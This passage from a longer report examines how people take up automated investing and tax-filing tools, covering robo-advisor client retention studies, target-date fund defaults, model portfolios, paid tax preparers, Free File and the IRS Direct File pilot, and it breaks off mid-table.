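| More uncertain | 1 | 2 | ½ | 0.50 | Quits |
| More pessimistic | 1 | 1 | ¾ | 0.50 | Quits |
| More uncomfortable | 1.5 | 2 | ¾ | 1.25 | Quits |

The pessimistic, uncertain and uncomfortable clients all leave after the same bad year, so we can't tell from a single departure which trait caused it. We can tell more from clients' behaviour over time. After many years, a client's expectation depends almost entirely on the results she has seen, so her early pessimism and uncertainty fade, but her discomfort remains. Uncertain clients also react more sharply to losses.

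In months after the stock market rose, clients of low-retention advisers quit at a rate of 0.37 percent a month, compared with 0.28 percent for clients of high-retention advisers. The gap widened in months after the market fell, when the rates were 0.51 and 0.30 percent. Greig and colleagues concluded that high-retention advisers remove about 90 percent of the uncertainty that clients of low-retention advisers feel.

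Clients who had used the service longer barely reacted to falling markets, as the model predicts for people who have finished learning. High-retention advisers still cut quitting by 21 percent among them. Since pessimism should have faded by then, Greig and colleagues attributed most of the 23 percent to lasting discomfort with the algorithm, which a good adviser relieves.

That conclusion is the weakest part of the 2023 draft. Every client had access to a human, so the 23 percent measures the gap between better and worse advisers. It doesn't show how many clients would have left a software-only service. An attentive adviser would probably also keep more clients in a service with no algorithm.

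In the latest version of the study, *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (2025), Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues acknowledge that the advisers' effect may not be specific to automated services. They also replace the one-decision calculation with a model in which the client decides every month whether to stay. In the new estimates, clients with both kinds of adviser benefit from being in the service beyond its returns. The average client therefore seems to like being enrolled rather than feel lasting discomfort. High-retention advisers increase this benefit by the equivalent of an extra 0.3 percent of return a year, roughly what the service costs.

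For this estimate, Greig and colleagues assumed that clients joined expecting the extra return that advised clients actually earned, about 2.5 percent a year. If clients expected more, some of the apparent enjoyment is optimism about returns.

The new version also includes records of what advisers did. High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 minutes for the others, and the difference came from meetings that the advisers arranged before anything went wrong. Low-retention advisers gave their clients more time in bad markets, when it was too late to keep some of them. Their clients also spent about 16 percent more time on the service's website, probably looking for explanations that the other advisers' clients had already heard in person.

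After three years, 86.8 percent of clients with a low-retention adviser were still enrolled, compared with 90.6 percent of those with a high-retention adviser. In exit interviews, 29 percent of departing clients said they wanted to manage their own money, which was the most common reason, and another 6 percent disagreed with the investment approach. Clients of low-retention advisers were more likely to give reasons like these, while those of high-retention advisers more often complained about costs or returns.

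### Why the two studies disagree

Reher and Sokolinski can explain demand for robo-advisors without assuming any psychological benefit. Greig and colleagues first found lasting discomfort and then a lasting benefit, but in both versions clients' feelings about the service matter a great deal. The two teams' results may differ mainly because they studied different people.

Wealthfront's new middle-class clients had less than $42,000 and had picked a service with no human contact. Vanguard's clients were 64 years old on average and had $758,000 with the service. They had been Vanguard customers for almost 14 years, had previously managed their own investments and had to meet an adviser before they could sign up. People who dislike dealing only with software would be more likely to choose Vanguard than Wealthfront, so a human adviser should matter more to Vanguard's clients than to Wealthfront's,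 even if the general public cared very little about having one.

The two studies also concern different decisions. One models who joins, and such a model can work well without a term for feelings if people with strong feelings never apply. The other examines who quits, so it includes only people who were comfortable enough to join. Neither sample includes the large majority of investors who have never used a robo-advisor, so neither study can show how many of them stay away because of algorithm aversion.

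Surveys reach more people but measure only stated intentions. According to InvestmentNews' *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid*, Vanguard found that 88 percent of robo-advised clients would consider hiring a human adviser. Being willing to consider an adviser is a weak commitment, and Vanguard sells a service that combines automated and human advice.

### Receiving advice and having it carried out

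A robo-advisor can recommend a portfolio and leave the client to buy it, or it can buy the portfolio itself unless the client objects. To compare the two, Lambrecht and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in the UK in 2022 and invited them to a ten-week investment exercise. They told one group nothing about an algorithm. They promised a second group weekly recommendations from an algorithm, based on each person's attitude to risk. They told a third group that the algorithm would invest for them automatically, but that they could overrule it at any time.

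Lambrecht and colleagues gave each participant £50 of experimental money and paid 100 randomly chosen participants the final value of their portfolios. The cash-like option lost 10 percent a week. Two risky assets could each nearly triple the stake or lose 90 percent of it, and since they never paid off in the same week, a cautious investor did best to hold equal amounts of both. In week seven, a new asset appeared that looked attractive but always paid less than a certain mix of the other three.

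| | No advice | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the ten weeks | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Held only the cash-like asset in week 10 | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Money in the trap asset, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Adjusted the portfolio in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Split the risky assets correctly | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Average loss from poor choices | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |

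Offering an algorithm neither attracted people nor put them off. This is only weak evidence about real-world uptake, because participants were risking money they had been given and could ignore the algorithm.

The advice made a large difference once the exercise had begun. The last row of the table estimates the guaranteed sum that each person would value as much as her choices, given her attitude to risk, and compares it with the sum for the best possible choices. Advice alone saved £4.63 of the £50, and carrying it out by default saved another £2.82. More than a third of the benefit therefore came from sparing people the effort of acting.

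Some of the figures in the right-hand column follow almost automatically from how each group started. A participant who did nothing all summer stayed invested if the algorithm was acting for her. In the other two groups, all the money started in cash and stayed there until the participant moved it. The near absence of all-cash portfolios in the default group shows how rarely people overrule a default, not that they had come to like the algorithm. Participants could be stubborn when they disagreed with it. One preferred Asset D, which was the trap, and wrote to the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and that they would be overruling the bot from then on.

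The French asset manager Amundi offers a robo-advisor for workplace savings plans that proposes a portfolio and alerts savers when their holdings drift too far from it, but savers have to make the changes themselves. Bianchi and Brière (2026) found in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* that savers who subscribed were more attentive to their accounts, traded more, stayed closer to their target and earned higher returns. Brière works for Amundi.

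The study followed more than 18,000 subscribers and 20,000 people who had shown interest in the service but declined it, according to *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Bianchi. Comparing these groups is better than comparing subscribers with everyone else, but subscribers chose to join and may have been about to take more interest in their savings anyway.

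Bianchi and Brière also calculated that subscribers would have earned only slightly more if the algorithm had made every change itself. Lambrecht and colleagues found a much bigger advantage for automatic execution, probably because the assets they studied were so volatile. A holding that can lose 90 percent of its value in a week needs constant correction, but a portfolio of ordinary funds drifts slowly, so a saver who responds to an alert a month late loses little.

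Amundi's savers were much less likely to act on the alerts when share prices were falling. People in Lambrecht and colleagues' default group similarly departed further from the algorithm's choices after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. Acting on an alert in a falling market usually means buying more of the assets that have just lost value, and a saver who has to place the order herself can put it off. At Vanguard the algorithm placed the order, and clients who didn't want this could leave the service. Among clients who had negative returns since joining and whose advisers had low retention, about 0.6 percent left each month.

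## Target-date funds and model portfolios: automated investing chosen by employers and advisers

Like robo-advisors, target-date funds choose a mix of shares and bonds and adjust it by rule. At the end of 2025 they held $4.8 trillion of Americans' savings, according to Morningstar's *2026 Target-Date Fund Landscape* (Roy, 2026). That is six to eight times Morningstar's 2024 estimate of the assets held by robo-advisors. Custom target-date funds add $371 billion, according to 401(k) Specialist's *21% Rise in 2025 Tip Target Date Assets Past $5 Trillion Mark*.

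The gap was even wider in 2015. Roy's growth rate of 11.9 percent a year implies that target-date funds held about $1.6 trillion that year, more than 80 times what Cerulli counted in robo-advisors. Employers chose automated investing for most people in these funds.

### How a target-date fund works

Each target-date fund has a year in its name, and a worker of about 30 would normally hold the 2060 fund. The fund owns mostly shares while that year is far away and moves into bonds as the year approaches. The median fund has 93 percent in shares 45 years before retirement, and Vanguard's funds start at 90 percent.

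A hypothetical fund keeps 90 percent in shares until 25 years before its target date, then cuts this by 1.6 percentage points a year until it reaches 50 percent. Ten years before the date it has 66 percent in shares, so a saver with $200,000 in the fund owns $132,000 of shares and $68,000 of bonds. If prices stay flat and she adds no money, the fund will move $3,200 of her savings from shares to bonds over the next year without any action on her part.

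A target-date fund has no questionnaire and is based only on the saver's retirement year, not her other wealth or attitude to risk. Its mix of investments also depends heavily on its managers' views. One John Hancock series, which closed in 2023, started with 82 percent in shares and fell to 8 percent at retirement. Two workers of the same age can therefore carry quite different risks if their employers picked different funds.

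The funds are also cheap. Investors in target-date mutual funds paid an average of 0.27 percent a year in 2025, half what they paid in 2015, and Vanguard charged 0.08 percent. A typical robo-advisor charges about as much as that average, plus the cost of the funds it buys.

### How many savers hold them

Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026) covers 4.6 million accounts in workplace plans the firm administers. At the end of 2025, 84 percent of savers in these plans had some money in target-date funds, and 61 percent held a single target-date fund and nothing else, up from 2 percent in 2005. Target-date funds held a smaller share of the money, 45 percent, because people who build their own portfolios have larger balances. Their average balance was $332,565, compared with $77,198 for people with a single target-date fund. Only 1 percent of the single-fund holders made a trade that year.

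Vanguard's figures leave out workers with no plan, and about 70 percent of American private-sector workers have access to a plan of this type. In the plans Vanguard runs, 83 percent of eligible employees join. If every plan looked like Vanguard's, about 35 percent of private-sector workers would have all their workplace savings in one target-date fund. This estimate is rough because Vanguard is the largest seller of target-date funds and its plans may not be typical, but it is well above the 5 to 15 percent of investors who use robo-advisors.

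### Why employers started choosing

An employee with a 401(k), the standard American workplace savings plan, traditionally had to sign up, decide how much to save and pick funds from a menu. Under automatic enrolment, the employer deducts a set percentage of pay and invests it in a default fund unless the employee opts out.

In 2006 only 10 percent of Vanguard's plans worked this way. About a third of eligible American workers were not in their employers' plans, according to the Department of Labor's *Regulation Relating to Qualified Default Investment Alternatives in Participant-Directed Individual Account Plans* (2008). Employers worried that workers would hold them liable if a default fund lost money. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 addressed this concern, and the Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) set out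 the details.

US pension law shields employers from liability for losses that result from workers' own investment choices. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fiduciary relief for investments in qualified default investment alternatives* (2010), a worker who makes no choice is "treated as exercising control" over money that the plan puts in an approved default, so the employer gets the same protection as if the worker had picked the fund. The employer must still choose the fund prudently and send workers a notice that describes it. The Department of Labor's *Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2008-03* (2008) explains that the notice must cover fees.

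Target-date funds, other balanced funds and managed accounts all qualify as approved defaults, but 98 percent of the Vanguard plans with an approved default chose a target-date fund. By 2025, 61 percent of Vanguard's plans had automatic enrolment. In the inequality for when delegation is worthwhile, the Act reduced pL, the expected loss from an error, for the employer but not for the saver, who still bears the market losses.

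The SECURE 2.0 Act has since gone further by requiring most new 401(k) plans to enrol workers automatically. In March 2026 the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) proposed more protection for employers when they select plan funds. The proposal also covers default funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026).

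### What defaults do to savers

The classic study, *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), compared workers who joined a large American company before it introduced automatic enrolment with workers who joined afterwards. Among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company, participation was 37 percent under the old system and 86 percent under the new one.

Automatic enrollment also affected how much workers saved and where they invested. Nearly two thirds of the workers whom the company enrolled kept both the default savings rate and the default fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Madrian and Shea put this down partly to inertia and partly to workers taking the default as investment advice.

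Workers who join a company at different times may differ in other ways, so a before-and-after comparison isn't conclusive. A second company provides a useful check because it kept automatic enrolment but raised the default savings rate from 3 to 6 percent of pay. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, 15 to 24 months after joining, the share of employees saving 3 percent of pay was 28 percent under the old default and 4 percent under the new one, while the share saving 6 percent rose from 24 to 49 percent. A change in what new employees wanted is a hard way to explain a shift that large.

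Defaults may still give many people what they want. In a 2001 survey at a large employer, 68 percent of employees said they saved too little and 24 percent planned to save more soon, but only 3 percent did so. Another company first required new employees to say by a deadline whether they would participate, then switched to letting people sign up whenever they liked. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under the deadline, and participation under the sign-up system took two and a half years to catch up. Most people who had to decide chose to save, so much of the non-participation elsewhere was procrastination.

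That evidence is about saving, and is weaker evidence of whether people want a fund that manages itself. Vanguard's plans allow a rough test, because some still leave enrolment to the worker. In those plans, 53 percent of savers hold a single target-date fund, compared with 65 percent in plans with automatic enrolment. Nearly all plans have a default fund, though, so some of the 53 percent probably signed up without choosing an investment. Still, many savers seem happy to take a ready-made portfolio when their employer's plan offers one.

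Far fewer savers use a personalised portfolio. About three quarters of Vanguard's savers are offered a managed account, an advice service that runs the portfolio for them, but only 9 percent of those offered one use it. Managed accounts are the closest thing in the plans to a robo-advisor, and their uptake is about as low.

### How long the effect lasts

Automatic enrolment has a much smaller effect on long-run savings than on participation. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees who joined in the year after the change with 56,000 who joined in the year before. The table shows how the estimate shrinks for the four companies that introduced only automatic enrolment.

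| What the estimate includes | Increase in saving, percentage points of pay |
|---|---|
| First year at the company only | 2.2 |
| First five years | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Money withdrawn on leaving | 0.6 |

The first drop occurs because workers without automatic enrolment gradually sign up and raise their savings rates. The largest drop comes at the end, because workers cash out 42 percent of their balances when they leave a job. Automatic increases also do less than earlier research suggested. Only 43 percent of workers accepted the first increase, and 29 percent accepted the third.

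Nine companies is a small sample, and across all of Vanguard's plans about 63 percent of workers accept the first increase. When Choi and colleagues reran their estimates with Vanguard's higher acceptance rates, the combined effect of enrolment and increases rose only from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of pay.

A British study by Beshears and colleagues has a stronger design, because the government randomly assigned small employers a date for starting automatic enrolment. Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to workers' pensions and £7 to their unsecured debts, so the added debt offset roughly a fifth of the new saving.

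People stick with the default investment more than with the default savings rate, since almost nobody in a single target-date fund trades. But Vanguard estimates that the typical worker keeps a target-date fund position for just four years, probably because people change jobs. The new employer's default then applies.

### Advisers who hand over the portfolio

Automation also reaches investors through human advisers. A model portfolio is a ready-made list of funds with a percentage for each. An asset manager designs it, and advisers apply it to their clients' accounts. Assets following model portfolios from outside firms totaled $934 billion in March 2026, 46 percent more than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *2026 US Model Portfolio Landscape* (2026). The total excludes models that large brokerages build for their own advisers, so the full amount is larger.

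The growth rate probably exaggerates how quickly advisers are converting. The total rose by about $294 billion, but the 18 providers that track new money reported only $42.6 billion of net inflows in 2025. Some of the rest came from rising markets and from SEI, a large provider that reported its $56 billion for the first time.

Advisers told Morningstar that the main attractions of model portfolios were a simpler investment process, time saved and more attention for clients. Some advisers place the model's trades themselves, while others use a platform that trades for them. The models' funds cost an average of 0.35 percent a year, and clients pay their adviser's fee on top.

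A client in this arrangement has chosen a human adviser, and may not know that the adviser has passed the investment decisions to someone else. Morningstar explained this to investors in a 2026 article, *Your Advisor Is Not Choosing Your Holdings, and That’s OK*. Even the providers don't know exactly how many people follow their models.

### Is accepting a default delegation?

One objection to counting any of this as delegation is that a worker who ignores a form has decided nothing. The evidence partly supports this, since employees who save 3 percent under one default and 6 percent under another don't seem to have a firm view about saving that they are entrusting to anyone. The regulation has to treat them as exercising control because they haven't done so.

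The employer picked the fund, and the fund's managers buy and sell on the worker's behalf. She can leave whenever she likes, so by staying she delegates these decisions to them, but she doesn't show any confidence in an algorithm. If she took the default as advice, as Madrian and Shea suggest, she was trusting her employer's judgement. An adviser's client is in a similar position, except that the client deliberately chose to trust someone.

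The objection is therefore wrong about who controls the money, but it is a valid warning about forecasts. Uptake by default shows that people will put up with automated investing, but not how many would seek it out or pay for it.

Counts of uptake should separate people who chose automated investing from those whose employer or adviser chose it for them. Robo-advisors, target-date funds and outside model portfolios together hold about $6.4 trillion, using the latest figure for each. Robo-advisor clients, who chose the service themselves, hold roughly a tenth of that. According to Vanguard, about a third of target-date investors in its plans also picked their funds. If such investors held a third of target-date money nationally, the self-chosen share of the total would rise to a little over a third. The same distinction would matter for AI agents, since a bank or an employer could switch one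 on for all its customers or staff.

Deloitte forecast that robo-advisors would manage $5 trillion to $7 trillion by 2025. They fell short, but the forecast is close to the total for all three kinds of automated portfolio. The match is partly luck, because Deloitte expected younger investors to sign up, and employers and advisers made most of the choices instead.

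## Tax software and paid preparers

American employers can enrol their staff in an automated fund, but workers have to do their own tax returns or find someone to do them. After more than three decades of consumer tax software, paid preparers still handle most electronic returns. By 24 April 2026, they had filed 73.9 million, or 53 percent, and individuals had filed 65.3 million.

Professionals' share of returns depends on the time of year. By 20 February 2026, self-preparers had filed 23.6 million returns and professionals 17.8 million, according to the IRS. Over the next nine weeks, professionals filed 57 percent of the new electronic returns. People with simple returns who expect refunds probably file first, while people with complicated returns file late or ask for an extension. Professionals' share is therefore higher in full-year figures than in April figures. Bellor reported a 53 percent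 share in April 2024 in *Tax Pros Close Season Handling 53% of E-filings*. For the whole 2024 fiscal year, paid preparers filed 57 percent of electronic returns, or 85 million of about 150 million, according to Crandall-Hollick and Boddupalli in *We Don't Know How Many People File Their Taxes For Free*.

### Paid preparers since 1980

US law has required paid preparers to sign the returns they complete since 1977, so the share of returns they prepare is easy to track. The table combines five sources. *A Taxing Trend* (Keating 2006), written for the lobby group National Taxpayers Union, covers the years from 1980. *Changes in Tax Preparation Methods, 1993-2003* (Toder 2005) also separates filers who used software from those who worked by hand. *Return Preparer Industry Analysis* (Langetieg, Payne and Vigil) covers every return the IRS received from 2004 to 2013, and *Tax Filing and Take-Up*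 (Goldin, Homonoff and colleagues 2021) gives the split for 2018.

| Returns | Paid preparer | Own software | By hand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax year 1980 | 38% | 0% | 62% | Keating |
| Tax year 1990 | 48% | | | Keating |
| Tax year 1993 | 51% | under 8% | 41% | Toder |
| Tax year 2003 | 62% | 25% | 13% | Toder |
| Filed in 2007 | 60% | | | Langetieg and colleagues |
| Filed in 2013 | 57% | | | Langetieg and colleagues |
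| Filed in 2018 | 55% | 41% | 4% | Goldin and colleagues |
| Fiscal year 2024 | at least 53% | about 40% | at most 5% | Crandall-Hollick and Boddupalli |

The share of returns done by paid preparers rose for more than two decades, peaked at about 60 percent between 2004 and 2007, and then slowly fell to the mid-50s. About 2 points of the decline in the table come from a change of source. For returns covering 2003, Toder's figure is 62 percent, while the full count by Langetieg and colleagues is 60 percent.

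Tax software grew for its first decade without reducing paid preparers' share of filers. Between 1993 and 2003 software's share tripled and preparers gained 11 points, while the share of people using pencil and paper fell to 13 percent. Over the next 15 years software gained another 16 points, 9 of them from the pencil-and-paper group and at most 7 from preparers. Software's early growth was a poor basis for predicting that preparers would lose most of their clients, because it reflected a better way of doing one's own return rather than a substitute for hiring help.

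Keating attributes the rise of paid preparers mainly to complexity. The IRS estimated that the main tax form and its common attachments took 17 hours 7 minutes to complete in 1988 and 26 hours 48 minutes in 2004. The average fee at H&R Block, the largest chain of tax offices, more than doubled after inflation between 1980 and 2006, so falling prices can't explain the growing use of preparers.

By 10 April 2020, early in the pandemic, professionals had filed 20 percent fewer returns than a year earlier, according to The Progressive Accountant's *Professional efiles plunge*. Self-prepared returns were also down, since the government had moved the deadline to July. A year later, professionals were 10.6 percent ahead of their 2020 pace, and by 2024 Bellor described their share as steady for three years. Many clients seem to have waited for their preparer rather than switch to software.

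### Who operates the software

Nearly all returns now go through tax software, whoever prepares them. A preparer enters the client's documents into a professional program, which does the calculations and fills in the forms much as a consumer package does. The customer is therefore choosing who operates the program and who is responsible for the result.

Paying a preparer instead of using software adds very little arithmetic accuracy. In 2015 the IRS sent math error notices to 0.5 percent of people who used software or a preparer, compared with more than 16 percent of those who filed on paper, according to Javaid, Schafer and colleagues. Langetieg and colleagues likewise found a much lower error rate on returns that people prepared with software and filed electronically.

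A preparer can help more than software with questions of judgement, such as whether a grandchild counts as a dependant or how much of a car's cost is a business expense. The preparer also signs the return and can owe penalties for mistakes, although the client still has to pay any tax due. A software company does not sign the return. US regulations exclude anyone who provides only "mechanical assistance" from the definition of a tax preparer, as Swider explains in *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*.

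Professionals sometimes get these questions wrong. Keating describes a 1998 test in which *Money* magazine gave 46 of them the same hypothetical household. Their 46 answers all differed, ranging from $34,240 to $68,912, and none matched the one the magazine considered correct. In 2006 government auditors posing as customers visited 19 branches of large tax chains, and 10 of the preparers left out business income. Both tests are old, and the tax rules were unclear enough that even the testers did not claim to be certain. The results still suggest that some customers pay for help and get inaccurate returns.

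### What a preparer is worth to two filers

The inequality for when delegating is worthwhile gives different answers for wage earners and self-employed people. US filers without business income spend about 8 hours on their returns. NTUF's 2025 average for all filers was 13 hours and $290. If three filers in ten have business income, those filers average about 25 hours and $590.

*The Role of Tax Preparers in Individual Tax Optimization* (Avivi, Bilicka and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on fees. Between 2012 and 2017, people who itemised their deductions could deduct preparers' fees, so their returns record them. The average fee was $400, but fees stayed near $200 for the bottom 80 percent of incomes and reached about $3,000 in the top 1 percent. The table uses $200 for the wage earner. For the self-employed filer, it rounds $590 up to $600 because the $590 includes people who only bought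 software. It assumes that a preparer saves each of them half their time.

| | Wage earner | Self-employed filer |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the return | 8 | 25 |
| Hours a preparer saves | 4 | 12.5 |
| Value of that time at $21.60 an hour | $86 | $270 |
| Preparer's fee | $200 | $600 |
| **Fee left to cover** | **$114** | **$330** |

The value of the time saved covers a little under half the fee for both filers. The rest has to come from a lower tax bill or a smaller risk of error. The wage earner's employer has already reported her pay to the IRS, so if she takes the standard deduction, a preparer has little to add to what a program would find. The self-employed filer has dozens of expenses to classify. If she owes 30 cents of tax on each extra dollar of profit, a preparer who finds $1,100 of overlooked expenses saves her $330, which covers the rest of the fee.

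If their time is worth NTUF's $45.65 an hour, the gap shrinks to $17 for the wage earner and $29 for the self-employed filer. Hiring someone can therefore make sense even for a simple return if the filer is busy and well paid.

### How much tax preparers save

Avivi and colleagues used all US individual returns from 2011 to 2020 to study how preparers affect tax bills, by following people who changed preparers. Comparing people who hire preparers with people who don't would not isolate this effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. They predicted each person's tax from income, state and type of return, and measured how far the actual bill fell below the prediction. If a preparer's new clients regularly see their bills fall, and clients who leave see them rise, the preparer is probably responsible.

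The method fails if people tend to change preparers when something else in their finances changes. Avivi and colleagues found no trend in tax savings before people switched and no systematic change in income when they did. Moving to a worse preparer also raised tax by about as much as moving to a better one lowered it.

A preparer who was one standard deviation better than average cut clients' tax by 0.5 percent of income, or $400 a year on an income of $80,000. By the study's estimate, eliminating paid preparers for everyone would raise federal revenue by $54.4 billion, and doing so only for the top 1 percent of earners would raise $20.5 billion. The remaining $33.9 billion, spread over roughly 80 million returns, comes to about $420 each, twice the typical fee.

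The savings varied widely around this average, from about $50 after fees for the poorest itemisers to nearly $8,000 for the richest. Some of the savings may come from breaking the rules, since the IRS more often audited clients of the preparers who cut tax the most. A client who pays for such a preparer gets a larger gain, G, and a larger chance of an expensive error, p.

These results explain why 90 percent of the top 1 percent use a preparer, but not why preparers are also common among people with low and middle incomes.

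### Why people with simple returns pay

Filers may be good judges of their own costs. The Tax Policy Center (2005), a Washington research group, used an IRS model to estimate what each filer would spend in time and money with each method. After correcting for the fact that people with complicated returns are more likely to hire help, it found that each group had, on average, picked the method that cost it least. Software lowered costs for the people who used it but would have raised them for those who worked by hand, so a new tool can benefit its current users without benefiting the people who haven't adopted it.

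More people choose a tax-filing method for its ease of use than for its price. In *How People Choose Tax-Filing Methods*, Boddupalli, Crandall-Hollick and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 5,889 adults under 65 whose households had filed a return. Asked for the most important reason for their choice, 26 percent named ease of use, 20 percent cost, and 18 percent accuracy, including a lower chance of an audit. Among people who paid, only 9 to 12 percent put cost first, depending on income. This group includes people who bought software, so the survey doesn't isolate the reasons for hiring a preparer.

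*Behavioral Factors in Tax Preparer and Tax Compliance Choices* (Alm, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that separates some of these motives. Participants chose a tax preparer and decided how much income to report. They preferred preparers with a credential, even when it was expensive or had no effect on the outcome. They feared an audit however unlikely it was, and many hired expensive preparers even when they reported everything honestly and had little to fear. In terms of the inequality, they paid to reduce a pL that was already close to zero. It is harder to know how often people do this with their own money, but the experiment offers one reason why a wage earner might pay $200 for a return that software could complete just as well.

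### Fees that come out of the refund

A wage earner with no savings also has to come up with the $200. Many preparers offer a refund transfer, in which the IRS pays the refund into a temporary bank account, the bank deducts the preparer's fee and its own charge, and the customer gets the rest. SBTPG's *Give clients a pay-by-refund option with the Refund Transfer*, an advertisement to preparers, lists the bank's charge as $44.95.

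The transfer is an expensive loan for a customer who uses it only to postpone a $200 fee. If the refund takes three weeks, she pays 22 percent for three weeks' credit, equivalent to nearly 400 percent a year. She may not think of it as a loan, because she pays nothing out of pocket. Boddupalli and colleagues suspect that some people who said they had filed for free had paid without knowing it.

Americans spent at least half a billion dollars on refund products in 2017, according to *Tax Refund Products*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). On six of nine visits, GAO investigators posing as customers asked for printed information about fees and did not get it. Some websites showed the fee only after customers had begun their returns, when comparing prices was inconvenient.

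Postponing the fee may still be a minor reason to use a paid preparer. Bloomberg Law's *Economic Analysis Deems Refund Transfers Valuable to the 'Unbanked'* reports an analysis that found fewer than half of those who buy refund transfers use them to pay a preparer. Low-income filers who pay for help also give much the same reasons as everyone else. Among those below twice the poverty line, 22 percent gave ease of use as their main reason, 18 percent accuracy, 15 percent a larger refund and 9 percent the speed of the refund. Paying out of the refund removes an obstacle for people who already want help, and it probably makes cheaper alternatives less appealing.

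### Free File

Since 2003 the IRS has partnered with software companies to offer free commercial tax software through Free File. The agreement sets an income limit so that about 70 percent of taxpayers qualify. In 2026 the limit was $89,000, and users had to start from the IRS website to be sure of paying nothing, according to the IRS's *Free options and resources for preparing and filing taxes in 2026* (2026).

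Very few eligible households use Free File. In 2025 about 98 million households were eligible for the program, and about 2.7 million returns were filed through it, according to the Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025).

The companies that supplied the free software also sold paid versions, and critics accused them of steering customers towards those. Boddupalli and colleagues cite a 2019 ProPublica investigation, headlined "Here's How TurboTax Just Tricked You Into Paying to File Your Taxes", and a 2024 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that H&R Block pressured people into overpaying. TurboTax and H&R Block have left Free File but still advertise their own free versions. Customers who start one expecting to pay nothing may see offers for upgrades and expert help along the way.

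Free use of these versions is shrinking. Intuit, which owns TurboTax, reported 8 million free returns in 2025, down from 10 million the year before, according to Crandall-Hollick and Boddupalli. An industry group estimated in 2023 that commercial software handled about 26 million free returns outside Free File. Nobody can check that estimate because the IRS doesn't record what people pay to file.

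Many eligible people do not know about the official program. In a 2018 survey cited by Javaid and colleagues, 72 percent of people earning $62,000 or less did not know that they qualified for free help. In March 2019 the IRS sent one letter about free filing to each of about 56,000 randomly chosen people with low incomes who had not filed a return the previous year. Goldin and colleagues compared them with similar people who got no letter and found that the letter raised the share who filed by only about 1 percentage point. About 80 percent of the extra filers claimed a refund, so many of the people who ignored the letter were probably giving up money.

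The experiment covered people who had not filed, and their reasons may differ from those of someone who pays a preparer every year. A government shutdown also delayed the letters until late in the season. Still, the result shows that when people are told about a free service that would benefit them, nearly all of them may carry on as before.

### Direct File

In 2024 the IRS began offering its own tax filing program, Direct File, which asked users questions, as commercial software does, and sent their returns straight to the IRS. It covered wages, a few other kinds of income and the most common credits, but not self-employment income. It was open in 12 states in its first year and 25 in its second.

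| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 | 25 |
| Eligible households | 15.4 million | 32.2 million |
| People who signed in | 423,000 | 751,000 |
| Returns the IRS accepted | 140,803 | 296,531 |
| Share of eligible households | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The sign-in figures come from TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes. The estimates of eligible households come from *Direct File usage and cost levels* (Zucker and Given, 2026), and the 2024 estimate is the IRS's revision of its original 19 million. Given led Direct File at the IRS, and both Zucker and Given argue for bringing it back.

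Route Fifty's *Direct File is 'beloved by its users,' internal IRS report says* (2025) reported that 94 percent of users surveyed in 2025 rated the service excellent or above average. The survey left out everyone who gave up, so the score describes only people for whom the program worked. TIGTA found that 59 percent of the people who signed in did not file through Direct File. Some found that their state or type of income was not eligible, and others ran into technical faults.

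Surveys taken before or during the pilot suggested far greater demand. The closer the question came to a real choice, the smaller the demand looked:

- In Tax Policy Center's *Most Americans Are Interested in Using IRS Direct File* (2025), 73 percent of filers said they were somewhat or very interested.
- In IRS surveys from 2022 and 2023, fewer than 30 percent were "very interested" in an IRS tool.
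- In a 2023 survey by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, 15 percent chose a Direct File option for a simple return, when the alternatives were their current software at no charge and a return prepared by the IRS.
- In practice, 0.9 percent of eligible households filed this way.

A.T. Kearney's survey overstated the demand for robo-advisors in a similar way.

The government announced in October 2025 that it would suspend Direct File, and the service did not open for the 2026 filing season. The Treasury blamed low use and a cost of at least $41 million, or $138 per accepted return. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the private sector can do a better job", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Says Direct File Won't Be Around for 2026 Tax Filing Season*.

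The cost per return is a poor measure of a new service, because most of the spending is fixed. Zucker and Given estimate about $40 million a year for technology and $8 a user for customer support. On those figures, 10 million returns would cost $12 each. They project that use could have reached 9.3 million returns by 2028 if the share of eligible households using the service had risen from 0.9 to 12 percent. Free File has never come close to that share in more than 20 years.

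### Price or publicity

Direct File's supporters blame its low use on a lack of publicity. Its managers told TIGTA that outreach was inadequate and that news reports in February 2025 had wrongly announced its end. Zucker and Given report that before the 2024 election, the team expected between 500,000 and 2 million returns for 2025. Advertising would also have been difficult because only 29 percent of taxpayers in the participating states qualified. In *Direct File promotion and outreach*, the Economic Security Project advises against campaigns that explain eligibility rules, because they rarely work.

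In a 2024 IRS survey, about half of taxpayers said they had heard of Free File and 19 percent had heard of Direct File. If eligible people were as well informed as taxpayers overall, dividing the share of them who used each service by the share who had heard of it gives a rough estimate of use among those who knew about it, and so of how much awareness could account for.

| | Free File | Direct File |
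|---|---|---|
| Eligible households, 2025 | 98 million | 32 million |
| Had heard of it, 2024 survey | about 50% | 19% |
| Eligible and aware | 49 million | 6.1 million |
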